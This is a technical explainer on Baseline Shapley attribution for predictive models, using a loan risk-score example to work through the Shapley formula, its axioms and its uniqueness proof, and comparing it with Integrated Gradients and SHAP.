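# Baseline Shapley attribution: explaining a model's output against a reference input, and how this relates to SHAP

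## How the calculation works

Baseline Shapley attribution explains a predictive model's output by comparing it with the model's output for a reference input that the user chooses. It divides the difference between the two outputs among the input features. For example, a bank that declines a loan application can compare the applicant's risk score with that of an approved applicant, and state how many points of the gap come from debt and how many from missed payments. The division rule comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of joint work. SHAP, a family of explanation methods, applies the same rule, and some versions of SHAP amount to an average of Baseline Shapley attributions over many reference inputs.

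The user only has to run the model on inputs they construct and record its numerical output. This requires no access to the model's inner workings, so the method works for a spreadsheet formula as well as for a neural network.

### Dividing a difference

The model is f, the input being explained is x (papers often call it the "explicand"), and the baseline, or reference input, is x'. The calculation must give each feature a number, called its attribution, so that the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x').

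If the model is a weighted sum, the task is trivial. A feature with weight b accounts for b times the distance between its value in x and its value in x'. The trouble starts when the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, as in this small risk score:

f = 2 · debt + debt · late payments

Each late payment raises the score more for a person with a large debt than for a person with a small one. The lender's records also hold a third feature, a region code, which the model never uses. The explained input is an applicant with debt 3, late payments 4 and region code 7, written (3, 4, 7), whose score is 18. The reference applicant, baseline A, is (1, 1, 2), whose score is 3. The calculation divides the 15-point difference between the two scores among the three features.

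Changing one feature at a time does not account for the 15-point difference between the two applicants' scores. Raising only the reference applicant's debt to 3 lifts the score from 3 to 9, a gain of 6, and raising only the late payments to 4 lifts it from 3 to 6, a gain of 3. The two gains total 9, which is 6 points too few. If we start from the explained applicant instead, cutting only the debt back to 1 lowers the score by 12 and cutting only the late payments back to 1 lowers it by 9, for a total of 21, which is 6 points too many.

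Attributions based on slopes have the same defect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) gives the example of a firm that buys a good abroad, so its expenditure is amount × price × exchange rate. When the amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, expenditure rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the corresponding slope at the final values gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5. The Shapley rule gives about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to 86.

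### Coalitions and hybrid inputs

Shapley's rule applies to players who can work together in any combination. A set of players is called a coalition, and the value function v assigns a number to every coalition. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come in that day. If the owner knows the profit for every possible set of employees, they can use the rule to calculate a payment for each employee.

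As Chen and colleagues point out, a machine-learning model is not yet a game of this kind. It takes a full list of feature values, and there is usually no way to run it with the debt field missing. Somebody has to decide what "absent" means. Baseline Shapley settles the matter by substitution: an absent feature takes its value from the baseline. For a coalition S of features, the user builds a hybrid input that has the explained input's values for the features in S and the baseline's values for all the others. Then

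v(S) = f(hybrid input for S).

The empty coalition gives the baseline itself, so v(∅) = f(x'), and the coalition of all features gives the explained input, so v(N) = f(x), where N stands for the full set. With three features there are eight coalitions:

| Features at their explained values | Hybrid input (debt, late payments, region) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 1, 2) | 3 |
| debt | (3, 1, 2) | 9 |
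| late payments | (1, 4, 2) | 6 |
| region | (1, 1, 7) | 3 |
| debt, late payments | (3, 4, 2) | 18 |
| debt, region | (3, 1, 7) | 9 |
| late payments, region | (1, 4, 7) | 6 |
| all | (3, 4, 7) | 18 |

The eight inputs produce only four distinct scores, 3, 9, 6 and 18, because switching the region code never changes the output. Six of the inputs describe people who may not appear in the lender's files, but the attributions still depend on the model's scores for them.

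### The Shapley formula

The attribution of feature i is a weighted average of what happens to v when feature i switches from its baseline value to its explained value:

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out feature i. Here n is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and ! denotes the factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of feature i to the coalition S. In the original game-theoretic formulation, the empty coalition has a value of zero. Here its value is f(x'), but this constant cancels because the formula uses only differences between coalition values.

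With three features the weights are 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S holds one feature and 1/3 when S holds two. For debt the four marginal contributions are:

- from the empty coalition, 9 − 3 = 6, with weight 1/3
- from late payments, 18 − 6 = 12, with weight 1/6
- from region, 9 − 3 = 6, with weight 1/6
- from late payments and region together, 18 − 6 = 12, with weight 1/3

The weighted sum for debt is 2 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 9. The marginal contribution of late payments is 3 when debt is at its baseline value and 9 when debt is at its explained value, whatever the region code. Each case carries half of the total weight, so the attribution for late payments is 6. Every marginal contribution of the region code is zero, so its attribution is 0. The three attributions sum to 15.

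The factorials look arbitrary until one sees what they count. Suppose the user starts from the baseline and switches the features to their explained values one at a time, in an order drawn at random, crediting each feature with the change in score at the moment of its switch. There are n! orders. In |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! of them the features that come before i are exactly those in S, so the weight in the formula is the probability of that event. The same attribution is therefore a plain average over orders:

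φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ over all orders of ( v(features before i, plus i) − v(features before i) )

In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), Shapley described his value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random."

The example has six orders. In three of them, debt switches before late payments and the running score goes from 3 to 9 to 18, so debt gets a credit of 6 and late payments 9. In the other three, the score goes from 3 to 6 to 18, so debt gets 12 and late payments 3. The averages are again 9 for debt and 6 for late payments. The attributions must add up to the full change from 3 to 18 because the credits in every order do. This property, called efficiency, is one of several that together only the Shapley formula satisfies.

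*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) builds its version of the method from the effects of changing features alone and together, which gives another way to read the result. Of the 15 points, 6 appear when debt alone changes and 3 when late payments alone change. The remaining 6 appear only when both change. The rule splits such a joint effect equally among the features that produce it, so debt receives 6 + 3 = 9 and late payments receive 3 + 3 = 6. The equal split is a convention, since the model multiplies debt by late payments and a product has no inherent division between its factors. Half of the 6 points attributed to late payments would disappear if the applicant's debt were as low as the reference applicant's.

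Attributions can be negative. If the explained applicant had debt 3 and no late payments, the score would be 6. The calculation would then assign 5 to debt and −2 to late payments, which sum to the gap of 3.

### Where the method comes from

Shapley's 1953 paper dealt with games among people, and economists soon used the Shapley value to split shared costs. Each participant demands some amount of a service, the total demand determines the cost, and a cost-sharing method sets how much each participant should pay. The Shapley–Shubik method in this literature corresponds to Baseline Shapley with a baseline of zero demand.

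Sun and Sundararajan adapted the cost-sharing methods to a change between two arbitrary points. They had in mind formulas known exactly, such as the firm's expenditure, rather than models learned from data, but the calculation is the same. They also considered calculating attributions from zero for each point and subtracting one set from the other. In the risk-score example, the applicant's score of 18 divides into 12 for debt and 6 for late payments, and the reference applicant's score of 3 divides into 2.5 and 0.5. Subtraction therefore gives 9.5 and 5.5 instead of 9 and 6. The total is still 15, but its division now depends on how the model scores applicants with no debt and no late payments, even though neither of the two applicants being compared fits that description.

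The book chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* traces the use of Shapley values for single predictions in machine learning to Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 paper. The two had published a version in 2009 in which they retrained the classifier on every subset of features. In 2010 they used one trained classifier and fed it hybrid inputs, as Baseline Shapley does, but they averaged over all possible values of the absent features, treating those values as equally likely.

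Štrumbelj and Kononenko's motivating example was the logical expression (1 OR 1). If either value is hidden, the result is still certain to be 1, so a method that removes one feature at a time wrongly assigns both values zero importance. They considered all subsets and assigned 1/8 to each value, because the expected result is 3/4 when both values are hidden and the remaining 1/4 is divided equally. With the single baseline (0, 0), the result rises from 0 to 1, so each value receives 1/2.

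In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which brought several existing explanation methods under one framework and made Shapley values a standard tool. They defined the value function using expected outputs rather than a fixed reference input. By the end of the decade, there were many Shapley-based methods that gave different answers for the same model and input. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2020), Sundararajan and Najmi set out to classify these methods. They named the version with a single reference input Baseline Shapley, or BShap, and credited variants of it to earlier work, including Sun and Sundararajan's. They first circulated the paper in 2019 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2020.

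Finance is one of the fields that has adopted the method. In *Explaining Risks*, Chen (2025) prefers it to other Shapley variants for high-stakes use because it preserves more of the desirable axioms. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) consider using it to produce the reasons a lender gives a declined applicant, with an applicant at or just inside the passing score as the baseline.

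### What the user has to decide

The formula leaves four decisions open.

- The output: which number f stands for, such as a raw score, a probability or the score of one class among several.
- The grouping: whether every field in the record counts as a feature of its own or some fields switch together.
- The baseline: which input supplies the values of absent features, and hence which comparison the attributions describe.
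- The estimator: whether to evaluate every hybrid input, of which there are more than a million with 20 features, or to use a faster algorithm.

Chen and colleagues stress that the rule for absent features is separate from the estimator. Two programs can give different results because they compute different quantities or because one computes the same quantity less accurately, and these problems have different remedies.

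Sudjianto and Burakov group a borrower's revolving balance, credit limit and utilization into one block because utilization is balance divided by limit. Switching one of them without the others would produce an impossible record, such as a balance of half the limit with a utilization of 90 percent. Grouping also changes the attributions of features outside the block. Three separate features each get a third of their joint effect, but if two of them form a block, the block and the remaining feature each get half.

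### Raw score, probability or decision

Many classifiers compute a raw score and then convert it into a probability. The raw score is often in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of an event's probability to the probability that it doesn't occur. The conversion curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so adding one unit of log-odds raises a probability of 50 percent to 73 percent but raises 99 percent only to 99.6 percent. Because the Shapley formula averages differences in output, this nonlinear conversion changes the average.

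Suppose the lender reads the risk score minus 9 as the log-odds of default. The four scores 3, 9, 6 and 18 become probabilities of 0.002, 0.5, 0.047 and 0.9999. A lender might also care only about the decision, coded as 1 for a decline and 0 for an approval. The same model, applicant and baseline then give these attributions:

| Output to explain | Total to divide | Debt | Late payments |
|---|---|---|---|
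| Raw score | 15 | 9 (60%) | 6 (40%) |
| Probability of default | 0.997 | 0.725 (73%) | 0.272 (27%) |
| Decline if score is above 12 | 1 | 0.5 (50%) | 0.5 (50%) |
| Decline if score is above 8 | 1 | 1 (100%) | 0 (0%) |

Debt gets a larger share of the attribution on the probability scale because raising debt alone brings the applicant to a probability of 50%, while raising late payments alone leaves the applicant near the bottom of the curve, where it is almost flat. The decision scale is cruder because it registers only whether the score reaches the cut-off. With the cut-off at 12, neither change is enough by itself, so the two features share the attribution. With the cut-off at 8, debt alone is enough and late payments alone are not, so late payments get zero attribution even though they always add points to the score. The region code's attribution is zero in every case.

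The user also cannot convert one set of attributions into another. Scaling 9 and 6 proportionally so that they sum to 0.997 gives 0.598 and 0.399, which are not the probability attributions. To get those, the user has to take the same hybrid inputs, convert each output to a probability, and then apply the formula.

How much attributions differ between output scales depends on the model and on how the attribution method handles absent features. In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) studied simple models in which the log-odds are a weighted sum of two independent features. They found that the log-odds, probability and decision attributions could disagree about which feature is most important and even about the sign of an attribution. For an input with both features exactly at their means, the log-odds attributions are zero, but the probability and decision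 attributions are positive for both features whenever the average log-odds are above zero. This happens because their value function averages the output over the distribution of the absent features. Learning that a feature is at its mean doesn't change the expected log-odds, but it reduces their spread, which affects the average probability and decision because both are nonlinear functions of the log-odds. If the means are instead used as a single fixed baseline, every attribution is zero on any scale, because all the hybrid inputs are identical.

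Even with a single baseline, a feature's attribution can change sign when the output is measured in probabilities instead of log-odds. For example, in a model with an interaction between two features, switching the first from its baseline value to its explained value might raise the log-odds from 0 to 1 when the second is at its baseline value, but lower them from 5 to 3 when the second is at its explained value. The first feature's attribution is the average change, −0.5. In probabilities, the rise is 0.23 and the fall is only 0.04, so the attribution is positive, at about 0.10.

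The choice of output scale is easy to overlook in software. The SHAP library's documentation lists a setting for which output to explain. For a two-class model from XGBoost, a widely used program for building ensembles of decision trees, "raw" gives attributions in log-odds and "probability" gives them on the probability scale. Another option, "log_loss", explains the model's error on each case and can be used to find which features help or hurt its accuracy. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) includes summary plots of one model on the log-odds and probability scales, and the important features are ordered differently in each.

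The raw score is usually the better choice for inspecting how a model works, because a model that is additive in log-odds keeps its simple form there. Each attribution is then a weight times a difference in values, and no other feature affects it. Probabilities are easier to communicate and suit a reader who will act on the probability itself. The decision scale seems hard to recommend for a single applicant, because the attributions can change sharply when the cut-off moves slightly. Whichever scale the user picks, the unit belongs next to the numbers, since "debt: 0.7" means something different in log-odds and in probability.

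The same issue arises when the user averages over several reference inputs. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of two equally likely log-odds, 0 and 4. Averaging the log-odds directly gives 2, but averaging the corresponding probabilities and converting the result back to log-odds gives 1.05.

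## What the axioms guarantee, and the comparison with Integrated Gradients

The user cannot directly test whether 9 points for debt and 6 for late payments is the right division, because no experiment on the lender's model can determine the true share of a joint effect. The usual defence is to list properties, called axioms, that any sensible method should have, then show that only one method has them all. Shapley stated his axioms for the value function v, but the user cares about the model f. In Baseline Shapley, every value of v is an output of f on some hybrid input, so properties of f carry over to v, but they may not in Conditional SHAP.

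### Six axioms about the model

Sundararajan and Najmi therefore state their axioms in terms of the model, the explained input and the baseline. Baseline Shapley satisfies these six:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x'). In the loan example, 9 + 6 + 0 = 15.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. The term 2 · debt gives 4 points to debt, and the term debt · late payments gives 5 to debt and 6 to late payments, which makes 9 and 6.
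- Dummy: a feature that the model never uses gets zero, as the region code does.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have the same explained value and the same baseline value, they get equal attributions. For debt · late payments alone, a move from (1, 1) to (4, 4) gives each feature 7.5.
- Affine Scale Invariance: the unit and zero point of a feature make no difference, provided the model's formula changes to match. Debt gets 9 points whether the lender records it in dollars or in cents.
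- Demand Monotonicity: if the output never falls when a feature rises, then raising that feature's explained value never lowers its attribution. A fifth late payment takes the applicant's attribution for late payments from 6 to 8.

Demand Monotonicity follows from the formula. Each marginal contribution is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). Raising the explained value of feature i doesn't change v(S), where feature i is still at its baseline value, and it cannot lower v(S ∪ {i}).

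### Where the equal split comes from

Shapley's uniqueness argument shows why debt and late payments share their joint effect equally. Sarpong and Commey (2026) sketch it in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, starting with a simple game in which a coalition is worth 1 if it contains every member of some set T, and 0 otherwise. Features outside T never change a coalition's worth, so Dummy gives them zero. The members of T are interchangeable, so Symmetry gives them equal amounts, and Efficiency makes each amount 1/|T|. Every value function is a weighted sum of such games plus a constant, so Linearity then determines its attributions.

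The weight on each game is the effect that appears only when all the members of T change together. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, define it through a "discrete derivative", an alternating sum of coalition values. For debt and late payments it is 18 − 9 − 6 + 3 = 6. The risk score's value function, less its constant of 3, is thus 6 times the game for debt alone, plus 3 times the game for late payments alone, plus 6 times the game for the pair. Writing Δ(T) for the weight on the set T, the Shapley formula becomes

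φᵢ = Σ Δ(T) / |T|, summed over all sets T that contain feature i.

The same calculation applies to the importing firm of the first section, whose expenditure rose by 86. The separate effects of amount, price and exchange rate are 1, 44 and 2. Amount and price have a joint effect of 11, amount and rate of 0.5, price and rate of 22, and all three together of 5.5. Amount is therefore assigned its separate effect of 1, half of 11, half of 0.5 and a third of 5.5, which is about 8.6 in total. The size of a feature's change does not affect its share of a joint effect, so amount and price each get half of the 11 even though the price rises twelvefold and the amount by only a quarter.

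### Why four axioms leave the method open

The classical axioms are Efficiency, Linearity, Dummy and Symmetry. They determine a unique method for Shapley's games, where each player is either present or absent, like an employee who comes to work or stays at home. But a feature can also take values between its baseline and its input value. For example, if debt is 1 in the baseline and 3 in the input, it could also be 2, and the classical axioms do not require a method to ignore such intermediate values.

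For the function (x₁ + x₂)³, with baseline (0, 0) and explained input (5, 1), the output rises from 0 to 216. Changing only x₁ gives 125 and changing only x₂ gives 1, so Baseline Shapley assigns x₁ the average of 125 and 215, which is 170, and x₂ the average of 1 and 91, which is 46. Another method splits each feature's change into two equal steps, treats the four steps as separate players, applies the Shapley formula and adds up the results for each feature. It also satisfies all four classical axioms, but it assigns 175 to x₁ and 41 to x₂. As the number of steps grows, these values approach 180 and 36.

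The limit is Integrated Gradients, which moves all the features together along the straight line from the baseline to the explained input and adds up the model's slopes along the way. Sundararajan and Najmi picture the inputs between the baseline and the explained input as a box. Baseline Shapley averages over routes along the edges of the box, while Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal.

Many other routes exist. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) restates a theorem about them for smooth (strictly, real-analytic) models. The theorem replaces Symmetry with Non-Decreasing Positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if no move from the baseline towards the explained input ever lowers the output. A method satisfies this condition together with Efficiency, Linearity and Dummy exactly when it is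 an average over routes that never turn back. Baseline Shapley is one such average, over n! routes.

Adding similar axioms does not distinguish the two methods. *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026) constructs a family of methods that put the features in random order and switch them from baseline to input values in batches, using Integrated Gradients within each batch. A batch size of one gives Baseline Shapley, and a single batch of all the features gives Integrated Gradients. The paper proves that every member of the family satisfies the same eight axioms, including the four classical ones, Affine Scale Invariance and Non-Decreasing Positivity, so any of these axioms used to justify Baseline Shapley justifies the rest of the family equally.

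### Uniqueness through cost sharing

Demand Monotonicity singles out Baseline Shapley. Sundararajan and Najmi prove this by reducing attribution to cost sharing, a problem already studied in economics. A cost-sharing problem is an attribution problem with three restrictions: the baseline is zero, no explained value is negative, and the output never falls when a feature rises. For such problems, Friedman and Moulin's *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* studies methods that are additive in the cost function and satisfy Dummy. Those that also satisfy scale invariance and Demand Monotonicity are the "random order" methods, which raise each demand from zero to its full value, one at a time, and take a weighted average over the orders. Adding Symmetry leaves only the Shapley–Shubik method, the cost-sharing counterpart of Baseline Shapley.

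A machine-learning model usually does not meet the restrictions, so the proof has to convert it. The applicant with debt 3 and no late payments illustrates the conversion if we leave out the region code. Compared with baseline A, that applicant's attributions were 5 for debt and −2 for late payments.

The first step recodes every feature as its distance from the baseline, counted so that the explained value is never negative. Extra debt u goes from 0 to 2. Late payments fall from 1 to 0, so the recoded feature w counts late payments avoided and goes from 0 to 1. The score becomes (u + 1)(3 − w). By Affine Scale Invariance the attributions stay the same. (The preprint of February 2020 decides whether to flip a feature by the sign of its explained value. It should use the sign of the explained value minus the baseline value, or this very applicant would end up with a negative feature.)

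The recoded score still falls when w rises, by at most 3 points per unit. The second step adds a linear function steep enough to cancel the fall, here 3u + 3w. Neither the sum nor the added function ever falls, so both are cost-sharing problems. Shapley–Shubik gives 11 and 1 for the sum, and 6 and 3 for the added function. By linearity, we can subtract the second pair from the first to get 5 and −2 for the recoded score. Because the cost-sharing theorem fixes both pairs, any method that satisfies all six axioms must give this result.

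Sundararajan and Najmi treat Efficiency as part of the problem's framing and omit it from the list in their final theorem. The theorem still requires it, because doubled attributions would also satisfy the other five axioms.

The main technical condition is that the model's slopes are bounded, as otherwise no linear function would be steep enough for the second step. Sundararajan and Najmi mention other minor conditions in the cost-sharing theorem without listing them. The proof as written does not cover an approve-or-decline rule, whose output jumps from 0 to 1, or a decision tree, whose output jumps at each split. Baseline Shapley still satisfies the six axioms for such models, but the proof no longer rules out other methods that satisfy them. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report criticism of the parallel theorem for Integrated Gradients, on the grounds that machine learning differs too much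 from cost sharing for results to transfer easily. Since both theorems rest on the same reduction, the uniqueness of Baseline Shapley probably deserves some of the same caution.

Even where the theorem holds, it does not determine which baseline to use. If the reference applicant had debt 3 and one late payment, the gap would be 9 points and late payments would get all of it. This attribution and the earlier one of 9 and 6 both satisfy the six axioms, so the axioms give no reason to prefer either reference applicant.

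### Integrated Gradients on the same inputs

Integrated Gradients assigns feature i the amount

(xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x' + α(x − x')) dα.

Integrated Gradients multiplies the change in each feature by the average slope of the output in that feature along the straight line from the baseline to the input. In the loan example this gives 9 and 6, the same as Baseline Shapley. The two methods agree whenever the model is a sum of products with no feature repeated within a product, because both split each product's joint effect equally.

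Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients differ when a product includes a feature raised to a higher power. In the cube example, the separate effects of x₁ and x₂ are 125 and 1, and their joint effect of 90 consists of 3x₁²x₂ = 75 and 3x₁x₂² = 15. Baseline Shapley gives each feature half of the joint effect, or 45. Integrated Gradients splits each term in proportion to the exponents, so x₁ gets two thirds of 75 and one third of 15, a total of 55. Adding its separate effect of 125 brings its attribution to 180.

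Sundararajan and Najmi characterize Integrated Gradients by a list of axioms in which Proportionality replaces Demand Monotonicity. Proportionality requires the attributions to be proportional to the explained values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. The Integrated Gradients attributions, 180 and 36, are in the ratio 5 to 1, as are the explained values. Both features enter the sum in the same way, so one unit of either should presumably get the same attribution. Integrated Gradients gives 36 per unit of each feature, while Baseline Shapley gives 34 per unit of x₁ and 46 per unit of x₂. If the features are amounts of the same thing, such as two debts in dollars, Proportionality is hard to dispute.

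The function min(x₁, x₂) shows the opposite weakness. Its output rises from 0 to 1 between the same two points. Along the straight line between them, x₂ is always the smaller value, so Integrated Gradients attributes the whole increase to x₂ and none to x₁. Baseline Shapley attributes 0.5 to each feature, because changing either one alone leaves the output at 0 and the increase appears only when both change.

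The February 2020 preprint of Sundararajan and Najmi's paper gives different Baseline Shapley values for this example, 2.5 for x₁ and −1.5 for x₂, and suggests reading them as x₁ pushing the minimum up and x₂ pulling it down. The paper's own definition gives 0.5 for each. The printed values result from leaving absent features out of the minimum instead of setting them to zero, so that x₁ alone is worth 5 and x₂ alone is worth 1. These values add up to 1, as Efficiency requires, but they violate Demand Monotonicity. When x₂ is at its baseline value of 0, its attribution is zero, and under that axiom raising x₂ to 1 cannot lower its attribution to −1.5.

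Integrated Gradients violates Demand Monotonicity. For the minimum of two features, it attributes the whole output to the smaller one. Suppose x₁ stays at 5 and x₂ rises from 4 to 6. At first x₂ is smaller and gets all 4, but then x₁ is smaller and gets all 5. The attribution for x₂ drops from 4 to 0, although raising x₂ never lowers the output. Under Baseline Shapley, it rises from 2 to 2.5. If both features equal 5, the slopes do not exist anywhere on the line from the baseline to the input, so Integrated Gradients is undefined.

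The straight line also depends on how a feature is recorded. Affine Scale Invariance covers changes of unit and zero point but not transformations such as logarithms, which credit models often use. If the lender stores the logarithm of debt and adjusts the formula to match, Integrated Gradients gives about 9.5 and 5.5 for the original applicant. Baseline Shapley still gives 9 and 6, because it uses only the applicant's value and the baseline value of each feature.

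The two methods also feed the model different inputs. For photographs with a black baseline, Integrated Gradients uses dimmer copies of the photograph, while Baseline Shapley mixes black pixels with original ones, which Sundararajan and Najmi consider less realistic. For the lender's records, though, Integrated Gradients uses unrealistic inputs, such as the applicant halfway along the line, who has 2.5 late payments and region code 4.5. It also needs usable slopes, which rules out ensembles of decision trees. Baseline Shapley therefore seems the better default for a table of mixed fields, and Integrated Gradients the better choice for smooth models whose features share a unit.

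### Monotonicity in later work

Lenders often know in advance whether a feature should raise or lower the score, so recent work has asked which attribution methods are consistent with that knowledge. Chen reports that Baseline Shapley preserves individual monotonicity, which means that a feature that never lowers v gets an attribution of zero or more. It also preserves pairwise monotonicity, which means that if adding feature j to a coalition always yields at least as high a value as adding feature i, then j's attribution is at least as large as i's. For example, a payment more than three months overdue should count for at least as much as a shorter delay, and the attributions will follow that pattern if the coalition values do.

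The guarantee is weaker for comparisons between two models. If a feature's marginal contributions are at least as large in one model as in another, its Baseline Shapley attribution is too. Chen notes that this does not hold when comparing one feature in the first model with a different feature in the second. Integrated Gradients does satisfy a condition of that kind, called symmetric monotonicity, so neither method is more monotone in every sense. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use this condition, together with Efficiency, Linearity and Dummy, to characterize Integrated Gradients.

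### Grouping fields

All these guarantees concern single features, and they can fail for sums of features. Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, give a credit example with three fields. Suppose they stand for the number of missed payments, the amount overdue and an external credit score. The log-odds of default are −10 + 10x₁ + 10x₂ − 10x₃ and the baseline is all zeros. Applying the formula to the probability of default gives these attributions:

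| Applicant | Missed payments | Amount overdue | Credit score | Missed payments plus amount overdue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2) | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 1.33 |
| (4, 2, 2) | 0.83 | 0.33 | −0.17 | 1.17 |

The applicant with more missed payments gets a higher attribution for missed payments, as Demand Monotonicity requires, but the total for the two payment fields falls. Four missed payments outweigh the credit score even without any amount overdue, so the amount overdue loses half its attribution. Integrated Gradients has the same problem, and its total falls from 2.00 to 1.50.

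The remedy is to treat the two payment fields as a single player and switch them together. The pair then gets an attribution of 1.00 for both applicants. This version, called group Shapley, uses the same formula with fewer players, and the group's attribution never falls when one of its fields raises the risk.

Grouping fields into a block also keeps the block's attribution from depending on how the lender happens to store the data. One lender may count short and long delays separately, while another counts all delays and long delays. In one of the paper's examples, the Baseline Shapley attributions for the two delay fields add up to about 0.5 under the first coding and 0.67 under the second, for the same applicant and the same model. Integrated Gradients gives the same total under both codings, but its total changes from 0.58 to 0.49 in another example when a company's retained earnings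 are replaced by the ratio of earnings to assets. Group Shapley gives the same total under any reversible recoding inside the block, because it only evaluates the model with either all of the block's explained values or all of its baseline values.

Chen, Chen and Ye also found the problem on a public credit-scoring dataset. One borrower had two payments at least 90 days late, two that were 60 to 89 days late and five that were 30 to 59 days late. Moving one payment from the 30-to-59-day class to the 60-to-89-day class made the record worse, yet the summed attributions for late payments fell under both Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients. The sum did not fall under the Owen value, which calculates an attribution for the whole group of features and then divides it among them with a second Shapley calculation. They recommend the Owen value where features form natural groups.

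Grouping can hide cases in which a feature would have made a difference. In the table, the credit score has an attribution of −0.33 for the first applicant because a good score would have offset either payment problem alone. With the payment fields in one block, the credit score gets zero because it can't offset both problems together. Grouping also weakens Symmetry. When two of three interacting features form a block, the Owen value splits the joint effect of all three equally between the block and the third feature. The third feature gets half and the other two get a quarter each, even if the model treats all three alike.

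The uniqueness theorem does not specify how to choose the blocks. The paper's examples suggest grouping fields that describe the same characteristic, especially if there is another reasonable way to record them. Larger blocks quickly become uninformative. For example, a block made of debt and late payments would get all 15 points, and the applicant would not learn which of the two mattered.

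## What SHAP computes and where baselines enter it

SHAP refers to both a theoretical framework and a software library. Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented the framework in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and released the library's first code. When a feature is absent, the framework averages the model's output over the values the feature might have, given the features that are present. Most of the library's algorithms instead take the absent values from a background set, regardless of the values of the present features. The library's SHAP values are therefore usually averages of Baseline Shapley attributions, though some settings produce a different quantity.

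### The 2017 framework

Lundberg and Lee noticed that six existing methods explain a prediction with the same kind of formula:

g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ zᵢ

Here zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, φᵢ is the feature's attribution, and φ₀ is the output when every feature is absent. For the loan applicant and baseline A, the formula is 3 + 9z₁ + 6z₂ + 0z₃. The six methods include LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs near the input being explained, and DeepLIFT, which passes attributions backwards through a neural network. Three of the six already used Shapley values.

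Lundberg and Lee then asked for three properties. Local accuracy requires g to reproduce f(x) when every feature is present, which amounts to Efficiency. Missingness gives zero attribution to any feature absent from the input being explained. Consistency requires that if every marginal contribution of a feature is at least as large in one model as in another, its attribution is too. They concluded that only the Shapley formula satisfies all three.

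The result also needs Symmetry, as Sundararajan and Najmi show with the function x₁ · x₂ · x₃. Suppose every feature is 1 in the explained input and 0 when absent. A method that always switches the features in the order x₁, x₂, x₃ gives the whole output to x₃, because the product stays at 0 until the last switch. This method has all three properties, yet the Shapley formula gives each feature a third of the output. The theorem holds once Symmetry is added to the list.

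The theorem is limited in that it takes the value function as given, and no extra axiom of this kind changes that. Lundberg and Lee chose the expected output given the values of the present features, but the Shapley values of any other value function have the same properties.

Lundberg and Lee's user study doesn't settle the choice either. It supports the Shapley formula but hardly bears on conditional expectations. They asked 30 people to divide a patient's sickness score of 2 between a fever and a cough, where the score would be 5 with only one symptom and 0 with neither. They asked 52 people to divide $5 among three men who answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and whose joint earnings equal the highest of their scores. The most common answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. The Shapley formula gives 1 to each symptom, and $3, $2 and $0 to the men. Absence has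 an obvious meaning in both stories (no symptom, or no correct answers), so the formula can use a baseline of zero.

### Three value functions

Let x_S stand for the explained values of the features in coalition S, and let "rest" label all the other features. X is a row drawn at random from the data. The three main value functions are:

- Baseline Shapley: v(S) = f(x_S, x'_rest), the output on the hybrid input.
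- Averaged-baseline Shapley: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]. Every row of the data serves as the baseline in turn, and v(S) is the mean output.
- Conditional SHAP: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S ]. The average covers only rows that have the explained input's values for the features in S.

A small example shows how they differ. A model returns x₁ and ignores x₂. The data contain only the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), which are equally likely, so x₂ always equals x₁. The input to be explained is (1, 1).

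| Present features | Baseline (0, 0) | Average over both baselines | Conditional expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Attribution of x₁** | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| **Attribution of x₂** | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

When only x₂ is present, the baseline (0, 0) produces the hybrid input (0, 1), whose output is 0. The other baseline produces (1, 1), whose output is 1, so the average over both baselines is 1/2. The conditional expectation is 1, because it excludes the row (0, 0), where x₂ is not 1, and the remaining row has an output of 1.

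The attributions of 1/2 and 0 are averages over two baselines. The baseline (0, 0) gives attributions of 1 and 0, and the baseline (1, 1), which equals the explained input, gives 0 and 0. In conditional SHAP, whichever feature comes first raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 1/4.

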